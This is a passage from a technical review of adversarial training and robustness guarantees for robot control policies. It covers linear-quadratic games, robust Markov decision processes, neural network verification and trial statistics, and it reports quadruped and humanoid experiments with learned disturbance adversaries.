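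RAPO needs more computation per step than ordinary training because every update uses the whole collection of simulators. Both tests were run in simulation, and they changed the physics but did not use a new adversary to attack the finished policy. Vinitsky and colleagues' swap test exposed weaknesses that were not apparent from high returns, so a similar attack on RAPO's policies would be worth running.

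## What robustness can be guaranteed

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a stated failure cannot happen within a stated set of scenarios. It can rule out a failure that the testers never triggered, which clean test runs, such as RAPO's 20 quadrotor flights without a crash, cannot do. Researchers have such proofs for small or simplified problems, but extending them to a neural network that controls a whole robot is much harder.

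### A game with an exact solution

In a linear-quadratic game, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the command and the disturbance, and all costs are squares. The smallest useful example has one number for each:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad \text{cost}=\sum_t\left(x_t^2+u_t^2\right).$$

Here $x$ could be a robot's distance from its target, $u$ its correction and $w$ a disturbance. Without disturbances, the rule $u=-Kx$ with a gain $K$ of 0.618 minimizes the total cost, which is 1.618 from a starting distance of 1.

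To measure robustness, start the robot at $x=0$, so that only the disturbance causes any cost, and find the largest possible value of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (x_t^2+u_t^2)}{\sum_t w_t^2}}.$$

H-infinity control keeps this amplification below a chosen bound. For gains between 0 and 1, the most harmful disturbance is a long, steady push. A push of 1 per step holds the robot at $x=1/K$, where its correction of −1 cancels the push. Each step then costs $1/K^2+1$, so the amplification is $\sqrt{1+1/K^2}$. The amplification is 1.90 at the ordinary gain of 0.618 and 1.41 at a gain of 1. Above 1, the robot overshoots, so pushes that alternate in direction do more harm than steady ones, and the amplification rises again. A gain of 1 is therefore the most robust, but it raises the cost without disturbances from 1.618 to 2, because the robot corrects the whole error in one large move.

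The same answer comes from a game in which the adversary pays $\lambda^2$ for each unit of squared disturbance, much as Morimoto and Doya's disturber did:

$$\min_u\ \max_w\ \sum_t\left(x_t^2+u_t^2-\lambda^2w_t^2\right).$$

If the adversary can't make a profit from $x=0$, the amplification is at most $\lambda$. Suppose the value of the game from state $x$ is $Px^2$ for some number $P$. Looking one step ahead gives

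$$Px^2=x^2+\min_u\max_w\left[u^2-\lambda^2w^2+P(x+u+w)^2\right].$$

When $\lambda^2>P$, the adversary's best push is $w=P(x+u)/(\lambda^2-P)$. When $\lambda^2\le P$, it has no best push, because a harder push always gains more than it costs. Substituting the best push and then the best correction gives the Riccati equation for this system:

$$P=1+\frac{P}{1+(1-1/\lambda^2)P},\qquad K=P-1.$$

The equation's positive solution is $P=\tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{1+4\lambda^2/(\lambda^2-1)}\big)$, which rises as the designer lowers $\lambda^2$. At $\lambda^2=2$, $P$ also equals 2, so the condition $\lambda^2>P$ fails. The equation has no valid solution for $\lambda^2\le2$, and no controller of any kind can reduce the amplification below $\sqrt2$.

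| Squared bound $\lambda^2$ | Gain $K$ | Actual amplification | Undisturbed cost from $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.618 | 1.90 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.758 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.884 | 1.51 | 1.81 |
| Approaching 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

Cutting the amplification from 1.90 to 1.66 adds about 3% to the undisturbed cost. The last step toward the smallest possible amplification, from 1.51 to 1.41, adds nearly 11% for a smaller reduction.

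The extra gain also protects against a wrong model. Suppose the real system is $x_{t+1}=(1+\delta)x_t+u_t$, so the model error acts like a disturbance of $\delta x_t$. Each step multiplies the state by $1+\delta-K$, so for positive $\delta$ the state shrinks only if $\delta<K$. The ordinary controller therefore tolerates positive errors below 0.618, and the robust one tolerates those below 1.

Real disturbances are usually part noise and part worst case. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) treats both in one problem, which reduces to ordinary control when there is no adversary and to H-infinity control when there is no noise.

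These guarantees cover every possible sequence of disturbances, but only for a linear system. A walking robot is roughly linear near one pose, but this approximation becomes inaccurate when a foot leaves the ground or a motor reaches its limit.

### When alternating training fails and when it converges

The linear-quadratic game is also a good test of RARL's alternating loop, because the right answer is known. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, ran the loop on the system

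$$x_{t+1}=2.7x_t-0.45u_t-0.15w_t,\qquad \text{cost}=\sum_t\left(x_t^2+u_t^2-2.0736\,w_t^2\right),$$

with a policy $u=-Kx$ and an adversary $w=-Lx$. The adversary's price corresponds to $\lambda=1.44$, and the equilibrium is at $K=-5.50$ and $L=0.88$. They used exact gradients, so noisy data can't explain any failure.

In their first example, training starts from $K=-4.6$. Without an adversary, this policy shrinks the state to 63% of its size at every step. But its amplification is 1.91, well above 1.44, so the adversary can always do better by pushing harder. When the loop froze the policy and trained the adversary, $L$ moved straight into the region where the system is unstable. The same can happen in the simpler example above with $\lambda^2=3$, where a robust controller exists but the ordinary gain of 0.618 amplifies too much to be a safe starting point. Training a policy without disturbances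 and then adding an adversary can therefore fail even though a good robust policy exists.

The second example starts from $K=-6.6$, whose amplification of 1.37 is within the bound. The adversary now converges, to $L=-2.56$. But when the loop freezes this adversary and trains the policy for long enough, the system becomes unstable again, no matter how small the steps are. This happens because the objective that the policy minimizes subtracts a penalty for each of the adversary's pushes. The frozen adversary pushes in proportion to the state, so the policy can lower its objective by letting the state grow.

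Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for a different schedule, which trains the adversary to convergence against the current policy, takes one small step with the policy, and repeats. If the first policy's amplification is below $\lambda$ and the steps are small enough, every later policy's amplification also stays below $\lambda$, and the policies converge to the equilibrium. After $N$ policy updates, the remaining error is at most proportional to $1/N$. This schedule avoids the second failure because it retrains the adversary after every policy step.

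A designer without a suitable starting policy can make one by first lowering the amplification directly. Starting from $K=-4.6$, Zhang and colleagues lowered the amplification until it was within the bound, after which even single alternating updates converged. Updating both players at once also worked in most of their tests from robust starting points, but there is no proof for it. Some schedules with several adversary updates per policy update failed.

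Other work extends the theory but still covers only linear systems. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for $\mathcal{H}_2$ Linear Control with $\mathcal{H}_\infty$ Robustness Guarantee*, showed that two of three gradient methods automatically keep an H-infinity bound at every update. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* studies the convergence of algorithms that estimate values while improving the policy.

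Deep versions of RARL satisfy almost none of the theorem's conditions. The robot is nonlinear, a neural policy's amplification is hard to compute, and the adversary rarely trains to convergence. The instability still seems to carry over. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, warn that on systems that are hard to stabilize, a strong adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy and can make the policy less robust.

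The theorem explains why training can fail, but its remedy may not work for deep networks. The remedy is to update the adversary many times per policy update, whereas Tessler and colleagues got their best results with ten policy updates per adversary update.

### The worst-case Bellman equation

Robust Markov decision processes drop the assumption of linearity but need a finite list of states and actions. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, start from the observation that an optimal policy can be very sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities, the chances of moving from one state to another. The designer therefore specifies a set of possible probabilities, $\mathcal P_{s,a}$, for each state $s$ and action $a$. The guaranteed return from each state, $v(s)$, then satisfies the worst-case Bellman equation:

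$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

As before, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and otherwise to one worth 20. If we leave out rewards and discounting, the action's value under the equation is $0.7\times100+0.3\times20=76$.

To solve the equation, a program starts with any guess for $v$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by $\gamma$, so at $\gamma=0.99$ about 460 passes reduce it to a hundredth. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) limits the probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and shows that solving the equation with the extra minimum has the same worst-case complexity as solving the ordinary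 equation. RAPO uses a sampled version of this minimum.

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proves that the main results of ordinary planning carry over if the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state and action independently of its choices elsewhere.

Assuming a rectangular uncertainty set often makes policies too cautious. Suppose a delivery robot can drive outdoors to a building and back, in a wind that blows steadily from the east or the west. A leg takes 30 seconds against the wind and 10 seconds with it, so the round trip takes 40 seconds in either wind. An indoor route always takes 50 seconds. A rectangular set also includes a headwind on both legs, which can't occur in a steady wind and would make the outdoor trip take 60 seconds. The robot plans for that case and goes indoors, which adds 10 seconds to every trip.

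Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the worst-case Bellman equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting state only if the uncertainty set is rectangular once all mixtures of its members are included. The theorem uses a slightly weaker form of rectangularity, in which the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

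Rectangularity is closely related to whether conditions stay fixed during a run. Grand-Clément compares two adversaries facing a policy that depends only on the current state. One can change the probabilities at every step after seeing the current state, and the other makes a single fixed choice from the smallest rectangular set containing the original set. Grand-Clément shows that both can do exactly the same amount of harm. If the wind could turn between the two legs, the cautious route would therefore be correct.

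The equation also ignores what a robot can gain by learning about a fixed condition. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément's, a robot repeatedly chooses between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the good door stays the same throughout the run. A robot that tries a door at random and then uses what it has learned is guaranteed an expected return of 4.29 at $\gamma=0.9$. The equation gives a guarantee of 0, because the adversary can make whichever door the robot picks the bad one. Under the weaker form of rectangularity, one door is always good and the robot may choose at random, but the good door may still change between visits. The guarantee is therefore 2.37, the value of choosing at random every time.

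Researchers have found several compromises:

- In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the probabilities may depart from their normal values at most $k$ times in a run. Adding the number of departures so far to the state makes the Bellman equation valid again. The policy then has to know this number, which is realistic for shoves but less so for a slightly slippery patch of floor.
- *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) replaces a non-rectangular set with a range of rectangular ones that contain it. The guarantee stays valid, and tighter sets reduce the caution. The most direct replacement requires solving a small optimization problem for every state and action on every pass.
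- *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) speeds up planning under the weaker form of rectangularity, in which every optimal policy may have to act partly at random.

These guarantees apply only to a finite table of states. If the position and speed of each of 12 joints are divided into ten values, there are $10^{24}$ states, far too many to list. Deep methods replace the table with a neural network's estimates, so the proof no longer applies.

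### Bounding the output of a neural policy

A more modest aim is to bound a trained network's outputs when its readings are slightly wrong. Interval bound propagation does this by starting with a range of inputs and calculating bounds on the output of each layer in turn.

Suppose one neuron reads a robot's tilt $x_1$ and its rate of tilt $x_2$ and computes $h_1=\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2)$. The readings are 0.3 and 0.5, and each may be wrong by up to 0.1, so $x_1$ lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The largest value of $2x_1-x_2$ comes from the highest $x_1$ and the lowest $x_2$, and the smallest from the reverse:

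$$2(0.2)-0.6=-0.2\ \le\ 2x_1-x_2\ \le\ 2(0.4)-0.4=0.4 .$$

After the negative part is cut off, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.4. For a single neuron this range is exact.

The ranges become too wide when neurons share an input. Suppose a second neuron passes on the tilt, $h_2=\max(0,x_1)$, and the motor command is $h_1-h_2$. Interval arithmetic subtracts the ranges and gives −0.4 to 0.2. The true range is −0.3 to 0, half as wide. The command could reach 0.2 only if $x_1$ were 0.4 in the first neuron and 0.2 in the second at the same time. Rectangular sets have the same weakness because they also ignore how quantities vary together. In a deep network, the excess width can grow with every layer.

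Branch-and-bound reduces the excess by dividing the input range into smaller boxes and bounding each one separately. Splitting the tilt range at 0.3 narrows the command's range to between −0.4 and 0.1. However, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving each input's range once gives 16 boxes for a system with four inputs and nearly 17 million for one with 24.

Recent work describes the same trade-off between speed and tightness. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes bound propagation as the scalable alternative to exact verification, which struggles with large state spaces and deeper networks. But *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) states that interval methods often give bounds too loose to be useful over large regions. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN,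 the subject of the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), combines tighter bounds with branch-and-bound. A 2025 paper cited in that tutorial extends branch-and-bound to networks with general nonlinearities.

A bound on one command also does not bound a whole run, because the range of possible commands leads to a range of possible next states, which leads to a wider range of commands. If each step doubled the width, an uncertainty of 1 millimetre would exceed a metre after ten steps. The 2026 work on contraction avoids this growth by training the controller along with a measure of distance under which nearby motions converge. The proof then requires checking a condition on each region of states rather than following a whole run.

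### Adding noise to obtain a bound

Smoothing gives a bound without looking inside the network at all. The robot adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every sensor reading before the policy uses it. A small false reading then hardly changes the distribution of what the policy receives, so it can't change the chance of success by much. If the robot succeeds in a fraction $q$ of runs with the noise alone, its success rate under attack is at least

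$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)-\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|^2}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\delta_t$ is the false part of the reading at step $t$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

If $q$ is 95% and the adversary alters a single reading by $0.1\sigma$, the guarantee is about 94%. If it alters 1,000 readings by that much, the combined size is $3.16\sigma$ and the guarantee drops to 6%. More noise raises the second term's denominator, but it also makes the robot worse at its task, which lowers $q$.

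The computation this method needs depends on the number of test runs, not the size of the network, so it works with very large policies. It suits short tasks or rare sensor faults much better than an error that lasts for a whole walk. The bound applies only to the noisy policy, so the noise has to stay on when the robot is in use. The bound covers false readings but not changes in the physics.

### Lyapunov functions

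For balancing and similar tasks, control engineers have long proved stability with a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. It assigns a number $V(x)$ to every state, with

$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\ \text{ and }\ \dot V(x)<0\ \text{ for every other state } x,$$

where $x=0$ is the target and $\dot V$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the robot moves. If $V$ always falls, the robot can't circle forever or drift away. In the one-dimensional example, $V=x^2$ works in discrete time. With a gain of 1 and a model error of $\delta$, each step changes $x^2$ to $\delta^2x^2$, which is smaller whenever $\delta$ is between −1 and 1.

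Finding $V$ by hand is difficult for nonlinear robots, so researchers train a neural network to represent it. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control*, train the controller and $V$ together, against an adversary that changes physical parameters, applies forces or adds errors to a learned model of the system. At a sample of $N$ states they minimize

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\max\big(0,-V(x_i)\big)+\max\big(0,\dot V(x_i)\big)+V(0)^2\Big],$$

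which is zero when none of the sampled states violates the conditions beyond the boundary cases. A separate search looks for states that break the conditions and adds them to the sample. The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for driving the system away from its target.

The test tasks included a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a car following a circle and a two-link pendulum. Wei and colleagues' controllers reached the target faster than the alternatives under both random and learned disturbances, while RARL and a standard planning method failed to stabilize the two-link pendulum. On a pendulum, the Lyapunov methods worked with intervals of 0.001 to 0.1 seconds between commands, while RARL did not reach the target when the interval changed.

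Wei and colleagues write that their policies enjoy a theoretical guarantee of stability, but they also acknowledge that a loss measured on samples can't guarantee the conditions everywhere. A search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. There is a further gap: their loss computes $\dot V$ under the disturbance that the current adversary chooses. Even a perfect score at every state would prove stability only against that adversary. A certificate for the whole perturbation budget needs

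$$\max_{\|w\|\le\varepsilon}\dot V(x,w)<0$$

at every state outside whatever small region around the target the disturbance makes unavoidable.

Getting a proof from a trained $V$ therefore requires a separate verification step, which limits how many state variables the robot can have. *Hyperlyve* (2026) reports that complete branch-and-bound often requires too much computation for complex, high-dimensional systems. Its method divides the state space along the boundaries where a piecewise-linear $V$ changes slope, then checks the pieces in parallel against the exact nonlinear dynamics. The 2026 paper on Lipschitz networks instead builds $V$ from networks with limited curvature, which gives tighter bounds on each box. Both methods make the search more efficient, but the number of pieces can still grow very quickly with the number of dimensions. The two-link pendulum has four state variables,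 while a 12-joint robot has at least 24.

### What a number of successful trials proves

Trials give a weaker guarantee that applies to any policy, however large. If a policy fails in at least 1% of scenarios, the chance that it completes 299 independent runs without failing is at most

$$0.99^{299}=4.95\%.$$

If a controller completes 299 test runs without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. If one run fails, the same claim takes 473 runs. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% at the same confidence takes 2,995 runs without a failure. RAPO's 20 runs without a crash show only that its crash rate is below 14%, again at 95% confidence.

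The policy must be final before the test begins. Suppose a team trains 50 policies, each of which fails in 1% of scenarios, and tests each one 299 times. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one policy passes all its tests is about 92%. To keep 95% confidence while choosing among 50 policies, the team needs either 688 runs without a failure for each policy or a new test of the one it picks.

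More seriously, the claim holds only for scenarios drawn from the tested distribution. If 1% of the test floors are wet and the policy falls only on wet floors, but on every one of them, its failure rate is 1% in the test and 25% at a site where a quarter of the floors are wet. The reweighting argument behind CVaR partly addresses this problem. If no scenario is more than five times as common in use as in the test, a failure rate below 1% in the test implies a rate below 5% in use. This bound does not cover scenarios missing from the test distribution.

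For the same reason, 299 failed attacks by one learned adversary bound the failure rate only against that adversary.

Calafiore and Campi's scenario approach, from the mid-2000s, lets the designer use the same random scenarios for both design and guarantee. It applies to convex problems, where any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable and a local optimum is always the global one. The designer draws $N$ scenarios and finds the best design that satisfies the requirements in all of them. In the approach's sharpest form, the design violates the requirements in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all scenarios, with confidence $1-\beta$, if

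$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta,$$

where $d$ is the number of quantities to choose.

A design with one quantity fitted to the sample again needs 299 scenarios. For example, an engineer who measures 299 random emergency stops and sets the safety distance to the longest of them can be 95% confident that it covers at least 99% of future stops from the same distribution. Two quantities need 473 scenarios, and ten need about 1,570, because each added quantity gives more freedom to fit the design to the sample.

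The theorem doesn't apply to training a neural policy on the worst of $N$ sampled scenarios, because that problem isn't convex. Even if it did, a network with a million parameters would need more than 100 million scenarios for the same 1% bound. Counting failures on fresh scenarios after training takes far fewer scenarios, and it gives the only guarantee in the table below that is usually available for a large deep policy without changing how the policy runs.

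| Guarantee | What it assumes | Does a deep policy trained by alternating gradients qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| H-infinity bound on amplification | Known linear dynamics | No, except approximately near one pose |
| Convergence of adversarial training to an equilibrium | Linear dynamics, quadratic cost, a robust starting policy, and an adversary trained to convergence before each policy step | No |
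| Worst-case return from the Bellman equation | Finite states and actions, a rectangular set, and exact values | No, because a network only estimates the values |
| Interval bound on a command | Known network weights and a limit on the error in each reading | Yes, but the bound may be too loose to be useful |
| Smoothing bound on success | Noise added to readings during use, and a limit on the total false reading | Yes, if the noise stays on, but the bound is weak over long runs |
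| Lyapunov proof of stability | Known dynamics, and conditions checked at every state for every allowed disturbance | Only after separate verification, which is practical mainly for small systems |
| Failure rate from trials | A fixed policy and independent scenarios from the distribution of use | Yes, whatever the training method |
| Scenario approach | A convex design problem with few quantities to choose | No |

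## Tests on real robots: a quadruped, a humanoid and an arm

Large neural policies rarely come with a useful proof of robustness, so the evidence for adversarial training on physical robots comes mostly from trials. The value of a trial depends on who or what chose its conditions. A policy that withstands the adversary it trained with may have learned to handle only that adversary's attacks, as Vinitsky and colleagues' swap test showed in simulation. A re-attack avoids this problem by training a new adversary against the hardened policy. So does testing on a hazard that no adversary chose, such as a wet floor.

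### The ANYmal quadruped

In 2024, Shi and colleagues attacked, retrained and re-attacked two walking policies for a four-legged robot called ANYmal. One is a small network that has no memory and uses only readings from the robot's own body. The other also uses scans of the ground ahead and stores information from recent readings. The second policy seldom fails in the field, and a team used it to win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest.

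They began with the simple policy, in simulation. The robot walked on flat ground at 0.4 m/s while forces of up to 100 N along each horizontal axis pushed its body. For a 50 kg robot, 100 N is about a fifth of its weight. Four standard push tests, run for 1,000 trials, never made it fall:

| How the push was chosen | Result |
|---|---|
| One random force, held constant | No falls |
| A new random force every two seconds | No falls |
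| The maximum force, in a new random direction every two seconds | No falls |
| A random force lasting 0.2 seconds | No falls |
| A learned adversary | Fell every time |

The learned adversary succeeded even though it could push the robot sideways in only one direction. A thousand runs without a fall put the failure rate under random pushes below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, but random pushes almost never form well-timed sequences.

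Fixed pushes are still a common measure of robustness. *ADP* (2026), which presents a method for training humanoids to walk, pushes a simulated robot in four directions and reports the largest impulse at which it stays up more than 80% of the time. The best policy reached 115.5 N·s. This measure is useful for comparing how policies handle large shoves, but it doesn't rule out a fall from small forces applied at the wrong moments.

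People aren't much better than random pushes at finding such moments. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simple policy, using joysticks that controlled the pushes and the sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and their robots stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. A learned adversary took 1.38 seconds, even though the experimenters limited it to five changes of output a second and gave it no joint readings. The comparison somewhat favoured the adversary, which had trained at length in simulation, but an engineer testing a robot by hand has the same disadvantage as the volunteers.

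### Realistic limits for the attack

Against the competition policy, the adversary had three channels (commands, orientation estimates and foot forces), with these limits:

| What the adversary changes | Limit | Largest change per 0.02-second step |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | ±0.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | ±0.5 rad/s | 0.05 rad/s |
| Estimated roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° | 0.3° |
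| Force on the feet | ±15 N | 1.5 N |

Shi and colleagues based the 3° limit on errors they measured indoors with a motion-capture system. They did not perturb the joint angles because modern joint sensors have negligible error. The force limit is only about 3% of the weight of a 50 kg robot.

The measurement shows that the false readings are a realistic size, but it doesn't show that their timing is realistic. A real estimation error drifts for reasons unrelated to the robot's next step, whereas the adversary always chooses the error that does the most harm at that moment. The attack therefore shows that errors of a realistic size can make the robot fall, but not how often they would. Shi and colleagues call the risk in ordinary operation non-negligible but don't estimate a rate.

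The attack needed any two of the three channels to succeed, and it also used the terrain. Near stairs, the adversary turned the robot into an awkward position at the edge before tipping it over. On flat ground, it tipped the robot over without turning it first.

In simulation, the same method also toppled a different four-legged robot. That robot used model-predictive control, which plans ahead with an explicit model of the robot, so the weakness isn't limited to neural networks.

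### Why the negative of the robot's reward produced no falls

In RARL, the adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. When Shi and colleagues tried this on ANYmal, the adversary never learned to make the robot fall. A walking robot's reward has many terms, such as those for matching the commanded speed, lifting the feet properly and limiting strain on the motors, and a clumsy step can lose points on several of them. A fall gives a reward of zero. Suppose the robot's reward is −1 per step when it walks clumsily. Ignoring discounting, an adversary that keeps the robot stumbling for another 500 steps earns 500 points, while one that knocks it over now earns nothing more. So the adversary learned to make the robot miss its commanded speed and to strain its motors.

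Their own objective rewards failure directly:

$$\max_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,(-1+h_t)\right]-\lambda\prod_i\|W_i\|_\infty .$$

The adversary $\nu$ loses 1 point for every step until the robot fails, so it does best by causing a fall early. The term $h_t$ adds bonuses for tilting the body, shaking it, and driving the motors past their torque limits. These bonuses guide the adversary before it has caused its first fall.

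The last term keeps the attack smooth. $W_i$ contains the weights in layer $i$ of the adversary's network, and $\|W_i\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one neuron in that layer. The product of these norms across the layers limits how much a change in the adversary's input can change its output. In a two-layer network with norms of 3 and 4, changing the inputs by 0.01 can change an output by at most 0.12. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily a large product counts against the adversary.

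With the full objective, training settled after 240 updates. Without the penalty of 1 per step, the adversary again failed to cause falls. It still succeeded without the bonuses for tilt and shaking, but needed 650 updates, and without the torque bonus it needed 720.

For designers who want to prevent falls, this is a serious objection to the standard zero-sum game. A policy gets little practice at staying upright if its training adversary only disrupts its speed tracking, no matter how much this lowers its return.

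### Retraining and re-attacking the quadruped

An attack found in simulation might exploit an error in the simulator rather than a weakness in the policy. To check, Shi and colleagues ran the attack on the physical robot, using only false orientation estimates and altered commands because they couldn't reproduce the foot forces precisely. With errors of up to 2°, neither the simulated nor the physical robot fell. With errors of up to 3°, both lost their balance, and the experimenters cut the physical run short to avoid damage. The match at both levels is good evidence that the weakness is in the policy.

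Shi and colleagues then retrained the policy in simulation, starting from its existing networks and keeping its original objective. Each simulated robot had a 5% chance of facing the learned adversary instead of the usual random disturbances, and the adversary now used all three channels. They kept this chance low because an adversary that easily topples the robot can make the policy too cautious if it appears too often.

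The retrained policy tracked its commands about as well as before:

| Terrain | Change in average joint torque | Change in average speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | +0.42 N·m | +0.002 m/s |
| Rough | −1.76 N·m | −0.006 m/s |
| Standard stairs | +0.26 N·m | +0.008 m/s |
| Random stones | −0.26 N·m | +0.006 m/s |

The largest increase in speed error is less than a centimetre per second. New adversaries then trained against the retrained policy with orientation limits of up to 5°, and none could make the robot fall in simulation or in physical tests. An operator also pushed the robot by hand during the physical tests.

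The re-attack follows a procedure that works for any hardened policy:

1. Freeze the policy.
2. Train a new adversary against it, with limits at least as wide as before.
3. Repeat with different rewards for the adversary, because each training run tends to settle on one way of causing failure.
4. If an attack succeeds, add it to the policy's training and start again.
5. Find the smallest limit at which an attack still succeeds, and report it as a measure of robustness.

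Shi and colleagues tried all five steps, though not all on the same policy. For step 3, they changed the weights in $h_t$ and obtained adversaries that made the robot fall over, hit its own leg with its body, or overload a knee motor.

Two experiments on the simple policy showed the value of steps 2 and 4. In one, an adversary that could push sideways in only one direction brought the robot down. After retraining, a new adversary that could push both ways also brought it down, mostly by pushing in the direction the first could not. In the other experiment, the policy had trained only on pushes close to its forward-backward line, and the first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. Retraining fixed that weakness, but a second adversary then toppled the robot by pushing it to the right, which a designer testing against only the first adversary would have missed. The robot resisted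 pushes from both sides only after a second round of retraining.

For step 5, they compared three other simulated policies on several terrains, each against its own adversary. The robot took the least force to topple when its policy was trained without random pushes. Training with random pushes of up to 100 N raised the force needed, but an adversary limited to the same force still toppled the robot. Further training against adversaries raised the force needed again, especially on uneven ground.

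A re-attack can fail because the policy is robust or because the search was poor. The same kind of search had worked against the original policy at 3°, so the method could find weaknesses of that type. But the new adversaries used the same channels and the same style of reward as the old one, and none altered the 208 readings in the policy's scan of the ground, which Shi and colleagues consider another likely weak point.

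The best independent evidence comes from tests on a wet, slippery whiteboard and a soft mattress, which no adversary had chosen. The robot quickly lost its balance on them with the original policy but kept its footing with the retrained one. The retrained robot also coped outdoors with rough slopes, slippery ditches, sand and steep mountain roads. Shi and colleagues don't report the number of physical runs, so we can't calculate a failure rate from these tests. They also compared the retrained policy with the original rather than with one given the same amount of extra training on random disturbances, so some of the improvement may come from the longer training.

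### The Unitree G1 humanoid

More recent work extends adversarial training to humanoids, which are harder to balance. In *Keep on Going* (2025; AAAI conference, 2026), Zhang, Cao and colleagues trained the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints, to walk over uneven ground that it scanned with a laser and to copy recorded human movements, including a dance.

The adversary in their method, SA2RT, chooses when to attack as well as how. On the steps it picks, it can alter the robot's readings, motor commands and motor strength within small limits. Joint angles may be wrong by just under 1°, the measured direction of gravity by about 3° along each horizontal axis, and the torque by 5%. For walking, it can also stretch the scanned ground heights by up to 20% and shift them by 2.5 cm.

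Each attacked step has a price:

$$\max_{\nu,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\big(\hat r_t-\lambda b_t\big)\right],\qquad b_t\in\{0,1\}.$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the adversary's reward for falls, tilting, rocking and vertical movement, and $b_t$ is 1 on the steps it attacks and 0 otherwise. In the walking task, a fall earns the adversary 1 and the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.1. Ignoring the smaller rewards, an attack therefore benefits the adversary only if it raises the chance of a fall by more than 10 percentage points.

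The penalty $\lambda$ on attacks has the intended effect. As the simulated robot approached a flight of stairs, the adversary did not attack until the transition onto the stairs, then attacked on a few time steps and made the robot fall. It also attacked more often on difficult tasks than on easy ones. In the movement-copying task, raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1 reduced the number of attacks and improved the policy. At still higher values, the adversary attacked too rarely to be of much use.

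The training game isn't zero-sum. If $V^{\text{adv}}$ is the total reward the adversary can expect and $V^{\pi}$ is the robot's, the two sides pursue

$$\text{adversary: }\max_\nu\ \big(V^{\text{adv}}-V^{\pi}\big),\qquad\qquad \text{policy: }\max_\pi\ V^{\pi}.$$

The adversary is therefore rewarded both for making the robot fall and for lowering its return. SA2RT keeps both terms, whereas Shi and colleagues left the robot's reward out of the adversary's objective. Zhang and colleagues give a different reason for departing from the zero-sum game. They argue that it doesn't guarantee that the adversary keeps getting stronger, so the policy may end up training against a weak adversary.

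Training starts from a policy that can already do the task, then alternates between 100 updates for the adversary and 100 for the policy. In simulation, the success rates were:

| Trained with | Random disturbances | SA2RT's adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 94.4% | 0% |
| SA2RT | **97.4%** | **95.7%** |

Domain randomization used the same ranges as the adversary, so it is a fair baseline. The last column is much harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new adversary against the finished policy. If they reused the one from training, the 95.7% shows only that the policy can withstand an adversary it was trained against. Without a documented test against a new adversary, the contrast between 0% and 95.7% is weak evidence of general robustness. Under random disturbances, the policy outperformed domain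 randomization by only 3 points, which is within the reported variation.

The evidence that SA2RT avoids excessive caution is better. With no disturbances, its walking policy had an average speed error of 0.19 m/s, compared with 0.25 m/s for domain randomization. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies against an adversary that attacked on every step. As they widened the adversary's limits, these policies' undisturbed walking deteriorated more quickly than that of SA2RT's policies. This comparison supports penalizing the adversary for attacking, because the two adversaries differed mainly in how often they attacked.

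### What the humanoid did outside the simulator

The physical G1 crossed five kinds of terrain without any adversary. Zhang and colleagues describe five groups of ten trials on each. SA2RT's success rates were:

| Slopes | Stairs | Gravel | Sand | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 93% | 90% | 95% |

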